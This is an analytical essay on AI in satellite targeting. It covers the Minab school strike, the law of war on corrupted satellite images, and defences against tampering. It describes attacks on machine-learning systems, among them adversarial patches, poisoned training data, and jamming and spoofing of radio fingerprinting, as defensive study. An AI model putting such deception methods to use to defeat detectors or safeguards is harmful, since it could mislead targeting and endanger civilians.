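The United States had intended to hit a base of Iran's Revolutionary Guards next to the school. According to a CNN investigation relayed by the Chinese state news agency Xinhua (2026), satellite images from 2013 showed the base and the school in one compound. By 2016 a fence separated them and the school had its own entrance. Images from December 2025 showed people playing in the school's yard. Despite these images, the target file still described the building as part of the base.

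People had several chances to correct the file. Senator Tim Kaine (2026) wrote to the Secretary of Defense that an analyst had reportedly raised concerns as early as 2019, yet the school "continued to be revalidated as a legitimate military target". The Decoder, citing the *Los Angeles Times*, attributes the failure partly to a missed note from an analyst and partly to computer systems that didn't exchange information.

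Both of the military's target databases also carried warnings that information about Iranian targets needed updating before use. According to Xinhua, Pentagon leaders were pressing for targets, so analysts first updated the mobile ones that most threatened American forces, such as missile launchers and aircraft. Many fixed targets considered less important were not updated. Senior commanders then bypassed the warnings for "expediency", according to two people quoted by CNN's Cohen in *US military hasn’t conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike*. Just Security writes that officers at Central Command reportedly worked out the coordinates without checking them against current images.

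It isn't clear how much AI contributed. O'Connor writes that media reports have blamed over-reliance on AI, along with the outdated intelligence and ignored warnings. Officials told The New York Times that new technology was unlikely to have caused the error, and Albergotti's sources blamed the people who build and check the target lists. The evidence about the old images and bypassed warnings is much more specific than the evidence that AI was at fault. Even so, software that lets commanders strike more targets in a day also gives analysts more targets to check, so it may have added to the pressure on them even if it didn't select the school.

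AI might have prevented the strike. Albergotti notes that comparing old and new images, or just searching the internet, could have revealed the school. The military had software for comparing images, but reviewers requested it only when something looked wrong, and it is unclear whether anyone requested it for this compound. Larry Lewis, a former US government adviser on reducing civilian harm, told O'Connor that armed forces don't get such features in their AI tools because they rarely ask for them.

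The case shows that a wrong label can go uncorrected for years, through repeated reviews, even when correct images exist. Nobody has suggested that hackers changed the file, but a planted label might also go uncorrected, especially if it confirmed what staff already believed.

Without a full examination of where each piece of information came from, investigators might also struggle to tell false data planted by an intruder from ordinary neglect. After a strike, American analysts assess the damage in three stages, the last of which draws on all the relevant images and other intelligence. Cohen reports that by early July nobody had ordered that third stage for Minab. An official told him that a separate internal investigation was meant to replace it. The Pentagon had still not released the findings by 26 November.

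Cohen reports that President Trump, when asked about the investigation, suggested without offering evidence that AI might have produced the satellite images showing pieces of an American missile. Officials who dismiss genuine images as fakes will find it harder to learn from such errors.

### One source or several

One corrupted satellite is unlikely to cause a strike if the later checks are independent of it. Suppose three checks follow the detector, and each rejects 80% of the false alarms that reach it. If the checks fail independently, only 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2, or 0.8%, of the false alarms would pass all three, which is two or three of the 297 in the earlier calculation. But if all three checks rely on the same image, the second and third may repeat the first one's mistakes, in which case about 59 would pass.

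Intelligence staffs know this and try to confirm a target from different sources. To fool them, an attacker would have to corrupt a satellite image, a drone's video and perhaps intercepted radio messages, and make them all agree. Very few states could do that for a target of their choice. The bus would be especially hard, because people in the town might photograph it or drive it away.

Checking a report with a second satellite offers less protection when the target is mobile. If the second satellite passes an hour later and detects no launcher, the first report may have been false, or the launcher may have left. An officer under pressure could easily assume that it left. Even then, there would be no launcher to strike at that spot, unless someone had already struck before the second satellite arrived.

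Combining data can also hide how little evidence there is. When a program merges many sources into one picture, a commander may see a launcher on a map without knowing that the label came from a single satellite. If other programs then copy the label, it can seem to have several sources. A well-designed system would show where each label came from and how old it is. But at Minab, commanders bypassed the warnings about old data.

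The pace of a war matters at least as much. O'Connor reports that American and Israeli forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, about one every 86 seconds. Many teams worked in parallel and had prepared many targets beforehand, so no one had to judge a target in 86 seconds. But the total rose to 13,000 within a month, and nobody could have prepared them all with equal care. Steven Feldstein of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace told O'Connor that the time operators have to check their intelligence is "exceedingly small". He also warned that a design flaw can have outsized effects when software does so much of the work.

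People under pressure can misjudge correct data too. In July 1988 the American warship USS *Vincennes* shot down an airliner, Iran Air Flight 655, killing all 290 people on board. The US Navy's investigation found that the ship's computers had correctly recorded the aircraft climbing, while crew members reported that it was descending as if to attack. More accurate sensors would not have prevented that mistake, because the crew needed time or someone to question their belief.

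A single false detection seems most likely to cause a strike at the start of a war, when it shows a mobile target in an area where the staff already expect launchers. For a fixed target, an intruder could probably do more harm by changing an entry in a shared database than by deceiving a satellite. The false entry would reach every office that uses the database and could remain in it for years before anyone attacked the target.

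### Collisions and weapons in orbit

A satellite can also make a dangerous mistake about an object in orbit. Bratu and Azcárate Ortega describe a satellite whose AI steers it away from debris. The AI malfunctions, by accident or because someone has tampered with it, and miscalculates the path of a nearby piece. The satellite then makes an unnecessary manoeuvre and collides with a working satellite. They also consider an adversary who feeds such a system false data to make a harmless satellite ram another one.

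In this case no commander has to approve an attack, because the manoeuvre itself does the damage. The main checks would be a ground controller with time to cancel the manoeuvre, independent tracking data, or a warning from the other satellite's operator. False debris could be fairly easy to expose, since several governments and companies track objects in orbit. But a satellite that acts on its own calculations may move before anyone compares them with that tracking data.

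Such a collision would not directly kill anyone on the ground, but civilians could suffer, as they did after the Viasat attack, if the destroyed satellite carried emergency communications or weather data, or if debris damaged other satellites.

Armed satellites are a separate danger because the same satellite could identify a target and attack it. On 14 September 2026, US Air Force Secretary Troy Meink said that the United States has "space control weapons" in orbit. *Meink: U.S. Has Orbiting Space Control Weapons* (Smith, 2026) notes that no public official had said this before. Meink did not disclose whether the weapons are kinetic (destroying by impact) or non-kinetic (such as jammers), according to Aviation Week's *U.S. Has Space Weapons On Orbit Now, Air Force Secretary Says* (2026). ABC News' *Air Force secretary acknowledges the US has weapons in space* (2026) describes the statement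 as a warning to China and Russia.

"Space control" normally means protecting one's own use of space and denying it to an enemy, so these weapons are presumably meant for other satellites. Nothing in the disclosure suggests that they can strike the ground. It is also unclear from the disclosure whether they use AI to recognise targets or whether a person must approve each use.

If an intruder corrupted target identification on such a weapon, it would probably attack a satellite, perhaps a civilian one mistaken for a military one. A jammer aimed at the wrong satellite could be switched off, and service might return within minutes, but an impact would cause permanent damage and leave debris in orbits that everyone uses. The target's owner might also see the attack as a deliberate act of war and retaliate against targets on the ground, where civilians could be killed.

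## What does the law require, and who is responsible?

Bratu and Azcárate Ortega note that no binding international rules deal explicitly with AI in space. Lawyers must therefore use older law to decide whether a state may corrupt another state's satellite images, and who is responsible for the deaths if a strike follows. That law includes international humanitarian law (IHL), the space treaties of the 1960s and 1970s, and the general rules on when one state owes another compensation. Its drafters had bombs and falling satellites in mind, so applying it to corrupted images sometimes gives awkward results.

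### How the law of war reaches a satellite

The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 has no rules for fighting a war, but its Article III requires states to carry out their space activities in accordance with international law, which includes IHL. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) and the IISL working group both rely on this article. Article III hardly matters for a strike on the ground, because IHL covers a bomb that falls on a hospital regardless of where the targeting image came from.

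It is less clear what happens to the space treaties once a war begins. Cannon, in *Targeting Dual-Use Satellites*, cites the *Oslo Manual*, a restatement of the law by legal experts, for the view that IHL prevails over space law between states at war. The manual also acknowledges that applying IHL in space may be controversial, because states have done so little there. Kuplic and Sawmiller (2024), lawyers at US Space Command writing in a personal capacity, take a narrower view in *Humanity on the final frontier*. They argue that a state defending itself may suspend a duty under space law that is incompatible with its defence, but an aggressor may not.

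The most important rules on targeting are in the *Protocol Additional to the Geneva Conventions of 12 August 1949*, a 1977 treaty usually called Additional Protocol I.

| Article | Rule |
|---|---|
| 36 | A state that develops or acquires a new weapon, means or method of warfare must determine whether international law would forbid its use |
| 48 | The parties to a war must always distinguish civilians from combatants, and civilian objects from military objectives |
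| 49 | "Attacks" are acts of violence against the adversary, in offence or defence |
| 51 | Attackers must not target civilians, attack indiscriminately, or cause civilian harm that is excessive compared with the military advantage they expect |
| 52 | Attackers may strike only objects that contribute effectively to military action and whose loss would give the attacker a definite military advantage |
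| 57 | Those who plan an attack must do everything feasible to verify the target, keep civilian harm to a minimum, and cancel the attack if the target proves not to be military |

The United States, Israel and Iran have not ratified the Protocol, but Kuplic and Sawmiller note that states outside it generally accept the rules on distinction and proportionality as customary law, which binds them anyway.

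The IISL working group uses Article 49's definition of an attack to decide whether a war exists, but that depends on whether states have resorted to armed force against each other. The group also confuses "attack" with "armed attack", the UN Charter's term for what entitles a state to defend itself. A hacker can break into a satellite without carrying out an attack under Article 49, starting a war or giving a state the right to defend itself.

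The group's phrase "indiscriminate damage" doesn't fit every strike on a misidentified target. If a commander honestly mistakes a building for a barracks and aims one missile at it, the attack isn't indiscriminate in the legal sense, because it is directed at a specific object that the commander believes is military. The main legal issue is whether the commander did enough to verify the target. The strike could be indiscriminate if the data were so unreliable that nobody could use them to direct a weapon at a specific military objective.

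An Article 36 review gives a state the chance to find such unreliability before a system enters service. A missile clearly needs a review, but it is debatable whether software that labels satellite images does. The software harms nobody by itself, though "means of warfare" can include equipment that an attack depends on. Article 36 also doesn't specify when a state must repeat the review, so it is unclear whether retraining the model requires a new one.

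### Is it an attack to deceive a satellite?

Several of these protections apply only to attacks, so the definition of an attack matters. Blowing up a satellite clearly qualifies. The ICRC argues that an operation expected to disable a satellite is also an attack, even if it causes no physical damage. Otherwise, a state could shut down a satellite on which water or electricity supplies depend without having to weigh the harm to civilians. The ICRC acknowledges that others disagree.

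Kuplic and Sawmiller describe the opposing view, in which "violence" means death, injury or physical damage, so jamming a signal isn't an attack. They report that the United States doesn't treat cyber operations as attacks if their effects are only temporary and reversible. US policy still requires commanders to consider how such operations affect civilians, but a government can change its policy more easily than a treaty.

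Other states are divided too. France said in 2019 that a cyber operation is an attack if it stops the targeted system from providing its service, even temporarily. Israel's deputy attorney general, Roy Schöndorf, said in 2020 that an operation is an attack only if it is expected to cause physical damage.

Kuplic and Sawmiller give two examples that test these definitions. In one, an intruder turns a communications satellite's antennas towards the Sun and overwrites its software so that nobody can turn them back. The satellite is undamaged but permanently useless. In the other, an intruder fills a satellite's image data with zeros, so that users receive worthless pictures. They don't say whether either example is an attack, but elsewhere they list deleting a satellite's data among the temporary and reversible effects. This suggests they wouldn't call the second example an attack.

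Neither example involves a convincing false picture, and the ICRC's test doesn't fit that case well, because a satellite that delivers its images on time is still working even if one of them shows a false barracks. On either view, the deception is therefore an attack only if its consequences make it one. The ICRC includes deaths that the operation could be expected to cause indirectly. The American rule on proportionality, as Kuplic and Sawmiller explain it, counts only direct and foreseeable harms.

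Even if the deception isn't an attack, Article 57 still requires constant care to spare civilians, because that duty applies to all military operations, not only to attacks.

### A hospital that looks like a barracks

Suppose states A and B are at war. A's hackers break into the data centre that processes images from B's military satellite. They alter the pictures of a hospital in A's territory so that it looks like a barracks, and B bombs it.

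Article 37 of the Protocol permits deceiving an enemy through ruses of war, such as decoys and misinformation, as long as they break no other rule. B's military satellite is also a lawful target, so breaking into its data would not by itself make A's conduct unlawful. If A had added a false barracks to an empty field so that B would waste its bombs, A would probably have done nothing wrong.

A's position is very different if it wanted B to bomb the hospital, perhaps to turn B's allies against the war. A could argue that the independent decision of B's commander broke the link between the hack and the deaths, but this argument seems weak because A was trying to bring about that decision. The statute of the International Criminal Court also covers people who commit a crime through another person, even an innocent one. In principle, A's officers could be guilty of attacking a hospital with B's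 aircraft, though no court seems to have ruled on such a case.

A might also have been careless rather than malicious. If its hackers tried to protect a real barracks by moving the label to the nearest large building without checking what that building was, they would probably have breached the duty of constant care. Article 58 also requires A to protect civilians under its control from the dangers of military operations, as far as feasible.

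If A and B were not already at war, the hack itself might count as an illegal use of force. Kuplic and Sawmiller cite an American example in which a cyber operation disables air traffic control and causes aircraft to crash. The United States would compare this to a physical attack because of its effects. The hospital case is less straightforward because B's commander chose to bomb the building, while the aircraft crash without any such decision.

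B's responsibility depends mainly on what it did to verify the target. Courts judge commanders on the information reasonably available to them at the time. Kuplic and Sawmiller trace this rule to the trial of Lothar Rendulic, a German general whose troops devastated Finnmark in northern Norway in 1944 because he expected Soviet forces to pursue him. The judges found the destruction unnecessary but acquitted him on that charge because he had honestly believed it was necessary.

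The rule doesn't protect a commander who ignored information that was easy to get. If B had a list of hospitals, its staff should have checked it, and if they had time to order a picture from another satellite, they should have done so. Under Article 52, attackers who are in doubt about a building normally used by civilians must presume that it is civilian. This presumption helps only if B's staff have a reason to doubt, and a skilled forger would try not to give them one.

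The 1999 bombing of the Chinese embassy in Belgrade suggests that in such a case B might pay compensation without anyone going to prison. In 2000 a committee advising the prosecutor of the UN tribunal for Yugoslavia concluded that the aircrew were not responsible for being given the wrong target. It also thought it inappropriate to hold senior leaders criminally responsible when another agency had given them wrong information. The United States agreed to pay China $28 million for the damage to its property and paid $4.5 million to the injured and the families of the dead.

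### What if B knew its system was vulnerable?

Now suppose that B's security staff had warned a month earlier that outsiders could alter images in the data centre, and that B kept using the images without extra checks. B would find it much harder to argue that relying on those images alone was reasonable. Its staff could have compared them with the original files from the ground station, or with another company's images.

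The warning has to be fairly specific to make this difference. A general warning that hackers can break into computers applies to all of B's sources, so it gives B's staff little reason to distrust one in particular. A report that an intruder had already altered two images in the same data centre would give them a much stronger reason.

Ignoring such a report could also expose individual officers to prosecution. Under Article 85 of the Protocol, wilfully attacking civilians is a war crime if it causes death or serious injury. In the ICRC's 1987 commentary, "wilfully" includes recklessness but not ordinary negligence. An officer who knew the images might be false and didn't care would be at greater risk of prosecution than one who had failed to read the warning.

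This could tempt an armed force not to look for weaknesses in its own systems, since it can't be blamed for ignoring a warning that doesn't exist. But the duty to do everything feasible to verify targets would mean little if staff never had to test the systems they use for verification.

State B's carelessness wouldn't excuse State A. Under the general law of state responsibility, each state is responsible for its own breach, and both can be responsible for the same deaths.

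### Proving who altered the image

To hold A responsible, B would have to prove that someone had altered the images and that this person was acting for A. The best evidence would probably be in B's classified records. Other states might also suspect B of blaming hackers to cover up its own negligence.

A court can demand strong proof that a state carried out an attack. In the 2003 *Oil Platforms* case, the International Court of Justice considered whether Iran had laid the mine that damaged an American warship in 1988. Other mines in the area had serial numbers matching those of mines found on an Iranian ship. The court called this evidence "highly suggestive, but not conclusive". The evidence against a state accused of a cyberattack could easily be weaker, because hackers can work through computers in other countries and imitate another group's methods. The court can hear such a case only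 if both states have accepted its jurisdiction.

If nobody can prove A's part, the victims may still have a claim against B. They would have to show that B failed to verify the target properly, but not who altered the images.

### Did the satellite cause the damage?

Under the Liability Convention of 1972, a state that launches a space object, or has someone else launch it, must pay for damage on the Earth's surface "caused by its space object", even without proof of fault. Damage includes death, injury and loss of property. In 1978 the Soviet satellite Cosmos 954 scattered radioactive debris over northern Canada. Canada claimed compensation, and the Soviet Union agreed in 1981 to pay C$3 million.

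In the hospital case, a bomb destroyed the building. On a narrow reading, a space object causes damage only physically, such as by hitting or contaminating something. On a broader reading, it could also cause damage through false signals or data. Even the broader reading would be hard to apply if the hackers altered the images in a data centre, because the satellite would have photographed the hospital correctly.

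The broader reading would also make the wrong state pay. B would be liable for the deaths because the satellite is B's, even if B had been careful, while A would owe nothing under the convention because it had launched nothing. If A claimed compensation for its hospital, B could avoid paying to the extent that it proved A had intended to cause the damage, but it would face the same problem of proof as before.

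### When the satellite belongs to a company

Article VI of the Outer Space Treaty makes states internationally responsible for their national activities in space, including those of private companies, and requires them to authorise and continually supervise these companies. If B had bought its images from a company in a neutral state, that state might be responsible for the company's conduct. But it isn't clear that selling images from a data centre is an activity in space, or that poor security there would break any international rule.

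In *Dual-Use Satellites and the Law of Armed Conflict*, Niiles (2026), a master's student at VU Amsterdam, sees a contradiction between Article VI and IHL. She imagines a company that operates a satellite under one state's licence. A second state's army uses the satellite in a war, so the satellite becomes a lawful target for a third state. The first state remains responsible for the company's activities, even though it never joined the war. Niiles fears that this could draw neutral states into conflicts.

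Attacking the satellite risks escalation, since few governments would calmly accept the destruction of a satellite they had licensed. But the two rules don't necessarily contradict each other. IHL determines whether the third state may attack the satellite, while Article VI determines who is responsible for the company's activities in space. Article VI doesn't make the licensing state a party to the war, or responsible for every strike in which the second state's army uses the images.

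### Commercial satellites as targets

On 26 October 2022 the Russian diplomat Konstantin Vorontsov told a UN committee that "quasi-civilian" satellites could become legitimate targets for retaliation. Ukraine was then relying heavily on commercial communications and imagery. The White House spokesman John Kirby replied the next day that the United States would respond to any attack on its infrastructure.

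Vorontsov was right that a commercial satellite can become a lawful target, but Article 52 sets a different test from retaliation. The satellite must contribute effectively to military action, and attacking it must offer a definite military advantage. A satellite that photographs troop positions for an army at war probably meets the first condition. One that labels vehicles as possible targets for that army would meet it more clearly.

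The second condition is harder to meet if the satellite belongs to a large fleet. Kuplic and Sawmiller point out that destroying a communications satellite may gain an attacker little if the enemy can easily move its signal to another satellite. The same should apply to images. If an army can get a similar picture from the next satellite an hour later, the attacker has a better military reason to disrupt the data centre that serves the whole fleet than to attack a single satellite.

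States also disagree about when future military use makes a satellite a lawful target. The US military's law of war manual counts an object's "intended or possible" future use, while the British and Australian manuals mention only intended use. Almost any imaging satellite has a possible military use. Kuplic and Sawmiller think most states would want specific intelligence, such as a military contract, before treating a civilian satellite as a target.

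Once a satellite is a lawful target, the attacker must still consider civilians, but the ICRC and many states disagree about how much. The ICRC would count the foreseeable harm from losing the satellite's civilian services, and would have the attacker disable only the military part where feasible. Kuplic and Sawmiller report that many states, including the United States, see no legal duty to count damage to the civilian parts of a satellite that is a military objective as a whole. They note that the American rule excludes mere inconvenience and temporary disruption. That exception might cover much of the damage the Viasat attack did outside Ukraine.

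The company's employees may also be at risk. Civilians lose their protection from attack while they take a direct part in hostilities. Kuplic and Sawmiller conclude that, under both the American and the ICRC tests, a civilian who operates a satellite to obtain or pass on targeting information is almost certainly doing so.

One could blame the armed forces for putting civilian companies in this position. The law professor David Koplow argues that the United States breaks the law by mixing military and civilian functions in space, because states must keep military objectives away from civilians. Kuplic and Sawmiller answer that this duty applies only "to the extent feasible", and that separate systems would be expensive and lack the military benefits of commercial ones. Their reading of the law is reasonable, but it does little to protect civilians who depend on a shared satellite.

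### How much human control does the law require?

The IISL working group isn't consistent about what it means by human oversight of targeting. In one passage it accepts a person "on the loop", who supervises and can intervene, and requires a person "in the loop" only in certain cases, such as the use of force. It then asks for people to always be in the loop. It also warns that an "on the loop" system could include a weapon that selects whom to kill by itself, because its operator may miss an alert in a large amount of data.

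Elsewhere in the same report, the group is more flexible, suggesting strict human control for high-risk uses and looser control for others. It notes that some states might regard responsible programming as enough human control, and that communication delays make real-time supervision difficult in space, especially far from Earth.

IHL has no explicit rule that a person must approve every machine decision. It places duties on the people who plan and decide on attacks, who can't meet them if they have no idea what a system will do. In 2019 a UN expert group on autonomous weapons concluded that human judgement is essential for complying with IHL, but it didn't require a person to approve each strike. The Pentagon's policy, which calls for "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", also allows weapons that select their own targets. Since 2021 the ICRC has called for a ban on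 autonomous weapons that are unpredictable or that target people, and for human supervision of the rest.

The group's demand is easier to meet for an observation satellite than it sounds, because someone on the ground can review each report before anyone uses it to choose a target, even though nobody can watch every calculation on a satellite that is often out of contact. However, reviewers often accept a machine's mistakes, and the review would satisfy the law only if the reviewer had the time and information to reject a mistaken report.

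### The working group's treaty references

The working group supports its argument for human control with principles it attributes to the *Convention on Prohibitions or Restrictions on the Use of Certain Conventional Weapons* (1980), or CCW. According to the UN disarmament office, UNODA, this treaty has a general framework and five protocols on particular weapons. Most of the group's references don't match the treaty's text.

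| Principle | Reference the group gives | What is there |
|---|---|---|
| IHL applies to autonomous weapons | Protocol I, Article 1 | A ban on weapons that injure with fragments X-rays can't detect |
| People keep responsibility | Preamble | General principles of IHL, with nothing about machines |
| Accountability for the use of force | Protocol I, Article 36 | No such article |
| Weapons reviews | CCW, Article 36 | No such article |
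| Physical and cybersecurity safeguards | Protocol V, Article 3 | Clearing unexploded munitions |
| Risk assessment | Protocol V, Article 9 | Measures to reduce the number of unexploded munitions |
| No harm to civilian research | Protocol III, Article 2 | Protecting civilians from incendiary weapons |

The CCW has only 11 articles, and its *Protocol on Non-Detectable Fragments (Protocol I)* (1980) is one sentence long. The group probably confused that protocol with Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, whose Article 36 does require weapons reviews.

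The principles closely follow the guiding principles that the UN expert group adopted in 2019. Under one of those, states should consider cybersecurity against hacking and data spoofing when they develop autonomous weapons. But those principles aren't binding. Parties to Additional Protocol I must review new weapons, but the CCW doesn't require states to protect satellites from hackers.

### Talks at the United Nations

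States have discussed autonomous weapons under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) since 2014. The treaty's expert group has been drafting elements of a possible agreement, and its mandate called for a report to the treaty's review conference in November 2026. The group works by consensus, so a few states can block a text that most others support. In November 2025, 156 states voted in a UN General Assembly committee for a resolution urging the group to finish its work. The United States and Russia were among the few that voted against it.

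The UN Secretary-General called for a binding treaty on autonomous weapons by 2026, but none is in force. A new protocol to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons takes effect only six months after 20 states consent to it, so one agreed at the November conference could not yet bind any state.

A treaty on autonomous weapons might not cover the satellites discussed here. The ICRC defines an autonomous weapon as one that selects and attacks targets without human intervention. A satellite that only labels buildings for an officer would fall outside that definition, unless it were part of a larger system that could fire without the officer's approval.

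Talks on space security have made even less progress. China and Russia want a treaty that bans weapons in space, while many Western states prefer voluntary rules on behaviour. One UN working group ended in 2023 without agreeing on a report. Its successor, whose mandate runs to 2028, held sessions in April and July 2025 without agreeing on an agenda or programme of work. Bratu and Azcárate Ortega found in June 2025 that diplomats had not yet discussed AI and space security in any detail.

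Kuplic and Sawmiller think a new treaty would be unrealistic and premature. They would rather see states publish how they interpret existing law, so that others know, for example, what those states would treat as an attack.

The ICRC has proposed that states refrain from operations that disrupt, damage, destroy or disable satellites needed for essential civilian services. Such restraint could prevent another attack like the one on Viasat, but the proposal would not clearly cover an attacker who falsified a military satellite's images while leaving the satellite running.

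## Which defences work on a satellite?

Each defence protects only one part of the path from the scene on the ground to the report that reaches a headquarters, so an attacker can target another part. The table lists the main defences and the attacks each one counters.

| Defence | Helps against | Doesn't help against | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Authenticated commands and signed images | Forged commands, images altered after signing | Painted patterns, decoys, stolen operator accounts | A few extra bytes per message, careful handling of keys |
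| Signed model files | A model swapped in transit or storage | A model poisoned before signing | A check at each update, storage for a spare copy |
| Robust training and patch detection | Patterns similar to those in the training data | Stolen accounts, edited labels, decoys | Much longer training, sometimes more computing per image |
| Onboard intrusion detection | Unusual commands and messages inside the satellite | Deception on the ground, intruders in a data centre | Power, computing, false alarms |
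| Interference detection | Jamming, crude spoofing | A slow, consistent forgery | A little computing |
| A second, independent sensor | Most falsehoods that affect only one source | A good decoy | Time, and another satellite |

### Commands and images that are hard to forge

An operator can authenticate a command by attaching a tag, a short code that only someone with the secret key can calculate:

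tag = MAC(key, counter, command)

A message authentication code (MAC) is a tag that the ground station computes from a command, a counter and a secret key. The satellite has the same key, so it recalculates the tag and rejects the command if the two tags differ. The counter goes up with every command, and the satellite rejects any value it has already accepted, so an attacker can't record a genuine command and send it again.

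A 16-byte tag adds 1.6% to a 1,000-byte message, which even a slow radio can carry. Fuller protection can add more overhead. Mattar, Piranda and colleagues consider IPsec, a common way to protect internet traffic, too demanding for small satellites (*What is Cybersecurity in Space?*, 2025). Keys also need careful handling, because an operator who loses them may lose control of the satellite.

A satellite can sign its images with a private key, and anyone with the matching public key can check the signature. If an intruder in a data centre adds a missile launcher to the picture, the check fails. However, it also fails after legitimate processing, because data centres correct distortions in every image and match its pixels to the map. The operator therefore has to keep the signed original for comparison, or have each processing step sign its own output.

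None of this helps against a painted object. The paint changes the light before it enters the camera, so the satellite records the scene correctly and sends an unaltered image with a valid signature, but the detector still gives the wrong label. A signature also doesn't help if an intruder changes the image on board before the satellite signs it. The access that the Thales team gained on OPS-SAT might have allowed this. The satellite should therefore sign images as close to the camera as possible, with a key that hosted applications can't read.

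### Recognising a satellite by its radio

Some older satellites transmit without any cryptography, and their owners can't add it. A ground station can still look for forged transmissions by examining the signal, which requires no change to the satellite. Each transmitter distorts its signal in a slightly different way because no two sets of components are identical, and a model can learn this distortion, known as a radio fingerprint.

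*SATversary* (Smailes, Köhler and colleagues, 2025) tested whether fingerprinting still works when an attacker targets the fingerprinting model. The attacks were against SatIQ, an existing system for the Iridium network's communications satellites, and used a dataset of 1.7 million messages from 66 satellites. The hardware tests sent signals between two radios through a device that imitates the distortions of a real radio link. Suitable radios can cost as little as $440.

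Jamming was the most effective attack. Ordinary noise needed about half the power of the genuine signal to make the system reject 50% of genuine messages, while a signal designed to disrupt the fingerprint needed a thousandth of the power or less. The receiver could still have read the messages at that level, so the defence itself made it possible to block them with much less power.

Spoofing was less reliable. Smailes and colleagues measured it by the equal error rate, the error rate when the system is set so that the share of genuine messages it rejects equals the share of forged messages it accepts. Guessing would give 50%. With a clear line of sight, the rate was 26% for simple replays of recorded messages and 40% when a model altered the replays to hide the quirks of the attacker's radio. With no line of sight, the alterations made almost no difference.

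The team also showed by calculation that an attacker could corrupt the examples SatIQ compares new signals with. If the system updates these examples automatically, a short series of crafted messages can gradually shift an example until it matches the attacker's transmitter. The attacker would need a way to get those messages into the system. An operator can make this harder by updating the examples manually or choosing them at random from recent messages.

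The best defence in the study was a detector first developed as part of the attack. To hide the attacker's radio, the team had trained two models against each other. One altered the replayed messages, and the other, later used as the detector, was trained to distinguish them from genuine ones. Against replays from the type of radio used in training, the detector's equal error rate was 0.4%, even for individual radios it had never encountered. On an older collection of replays from radios it hadn't trained on, the rate was 15.9%, about twice SatIQ's 7.7%.

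An operator who accepted a 15.9% error rate would reject almost one genuine message in six. That may be tolerable for an alarm that prompts someone to investigate, which is one of the uses Smailes and colleagues suggest, but not for a system that accepts or rejects messages by itself. Unlike SatIQ, the detector can learn from a single transmitter, so the owner of one old observation satellite could use it. However, it only identifies the sender, so it would not detect a false image sent by the genuine satellite.

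### Checking the model before it runs

To protect a model file, its developer signs a hash, a short number calculated from the file that almost certainly changes if any bit of the file changes. Before installing the file, the satellite recalculates the hash and rejects the file if the result doesn't match the signed hash. This stops an intruder who swaps the file on a server or during the upload, but not someone who poisoned the training data, because the developer would unknowingly sign the poisoned model.

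The check needs little computing, but replacing a bad model can take a long time. A 73-megabyte model, the size of the one that ran on the International Space Station, takes almost ten minutes to upload at one megabit per second, about as long as a satellite in low orbit stays in view of a ground station. At 9,600 bits per second, it would take 17 hours of contact. A spare copy on board avoids the upload, as long as the intruder can't change that copy too.

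A check at installation also misses bits that radiation or an attacker flips later. The satellite can repeat the check at intervals, including on the copy in its working memory.

### Training the model to expect deception

Robust training, usually called adversarial training, teaches a model with altered images as well as normal ones. For each training image x, a program searches for the most harmful small change δ, and the developer then adjusts the model's weights w to reduce the error on the altered image:

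minimise over w the average of [ max L(f_w(x + δ), y) ], with |δᵢ| ≤ ε

As before, L measures the error, y is the correct answer and ε limits the change. If the program takes ten steps to find each δ, training takes roughly eleven times as much computing. The developer does this extra computing on the ground, and the finished model runs as fast on the satellite as an ordinary one.

Robust training protects a model only against changes like those it was trained on. A model trained to resist faint changes across a whole image may still fail on a bold patch, and this training often lowers accuracy on normal images. Patch detectors can also fail on patches unlike those in their training data. Van Etten's did badly on two black-and-white patches, probably because it was trained on coloured ones.

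Another method, randomised smoothing, adds random noise to many copies of an image, runs the model on each and uses the most common answer. It can give a mathematical guarantee that changes below a certain size won't alter the answer. But a hundred copies need about a hundred times the computing, which is a lot for a satellite that has to process images as it takes them. The guarantee also covers only small changes, so it doesn't apply to a decoy such as an inflatable launcher.

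Robust training does nothing against a stolen operator account, because an intruder who logs in with one doesn't need to fool the model. They can point the camera elsewhere, replace the model, or edit a label after the model has finished. Authentication doesn't help much either, since the control software adds a valid tag to the intruder's commands as it would to the operator's. Better protection comes from physical login keys, narrow permissions, and a rule that a second person must approve risky actions such as uploading a model. These measures take staff time rather than power on the satellite.

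### Noticing an intruder on board

Many small satellites send raw activity logs to the ground, where people look for signs of an intrusion. Mattar and colleagues note that this can take hours, which may give an intruder time to hide. Software on the satellite could react in seconds, but it has to share a very small computer.

*Towards Resilient Intrusion Detection in CubeSats* (Fayyaz, Yang and El-Khatib, 2026) surveys the options for CubeSats, small satellites built from ten-centimetre cubes. These typically have 2 to 8 watts of power, so a detector that used half a watt would take up to a quarter of it. Many have processors with little spare capacity, and some have radios that send only 9,600 bits per second.

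The survey describes just one working intrusion detector designed for CubeSats. It uses one neural network to check the timing of messages on the satellite's internal network and another to check their contents. The scores below are F1 scores, which fall when a detector misses attacks or raises false alarms.

| Attack | F1 score |
|---|---|
| Flooding the network with messages | 99.59% |
| Slightly altering messages or their timing | 90.23% |
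| Recording genuine messages and resending them | 87.66% |

Its developers tested it on an engineering model on the ground. They planned to launch it in late 2024, but Fayyaz and colleagues found no public confirmation that it had reached orbit. The training data came from drones, whose messages may follow different patterns, so the scores could well be lower on a real satellite.

Even a good detector may raise too many false alarms. Suppose a satellite's internal network carries 100 messages a second, or 8.64 million a day. If the detector wrongly flags one message in 10,000, it raises 864 false alarms a day, and on most days there will be no attack. An operator could require several suspicious messages in a row before raising an alarm, but an intruder could then avoid detection by sending only one.

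Fayyaz and colleagues suggest combining intrusion detection with the software that already monitors a satellite for faults. This would save power, and the satellite's physical condition can reveal things that its messages don't. For example, a command to turn the camera may look normal even though the satellite is in the wrong place to photograph anything on its schedule. Fault detection is also more mature than intrusion detection. One model classified real telemetry from OPS-SAT with 98.4% accuracy, though the task was to detect faults rather than intruders.

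An onboard detector can't detect an intruder who changes a label in a data centre. Detecting that intrusion requires ordinary network monitoring on the ground, where far more power and computing are available.

### Interference and false positions

A spoofed navigation signal, unlike a jammed one, can look normal, so the satellite has to check the reported position against another source, such as its predicted orbit. Orbits are predictable over short periods, so a sudden jump of 145 metres should stand out. If the attacker moved the position by only a metre a minute, the same error would take almost two and a half hours to build up and might be mistaken for an error in the prediction.

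Since July 2025, Europe's Galileo system has offered authentication data with its civilian signal, so a suitable receiver can reject forged navigation messages. Authentication can't prevent jamming, and an attacker may still be able to record genuine signals and rebroadcast them with a delay. Receivers already in orbit may lack the software to use the authentication data.

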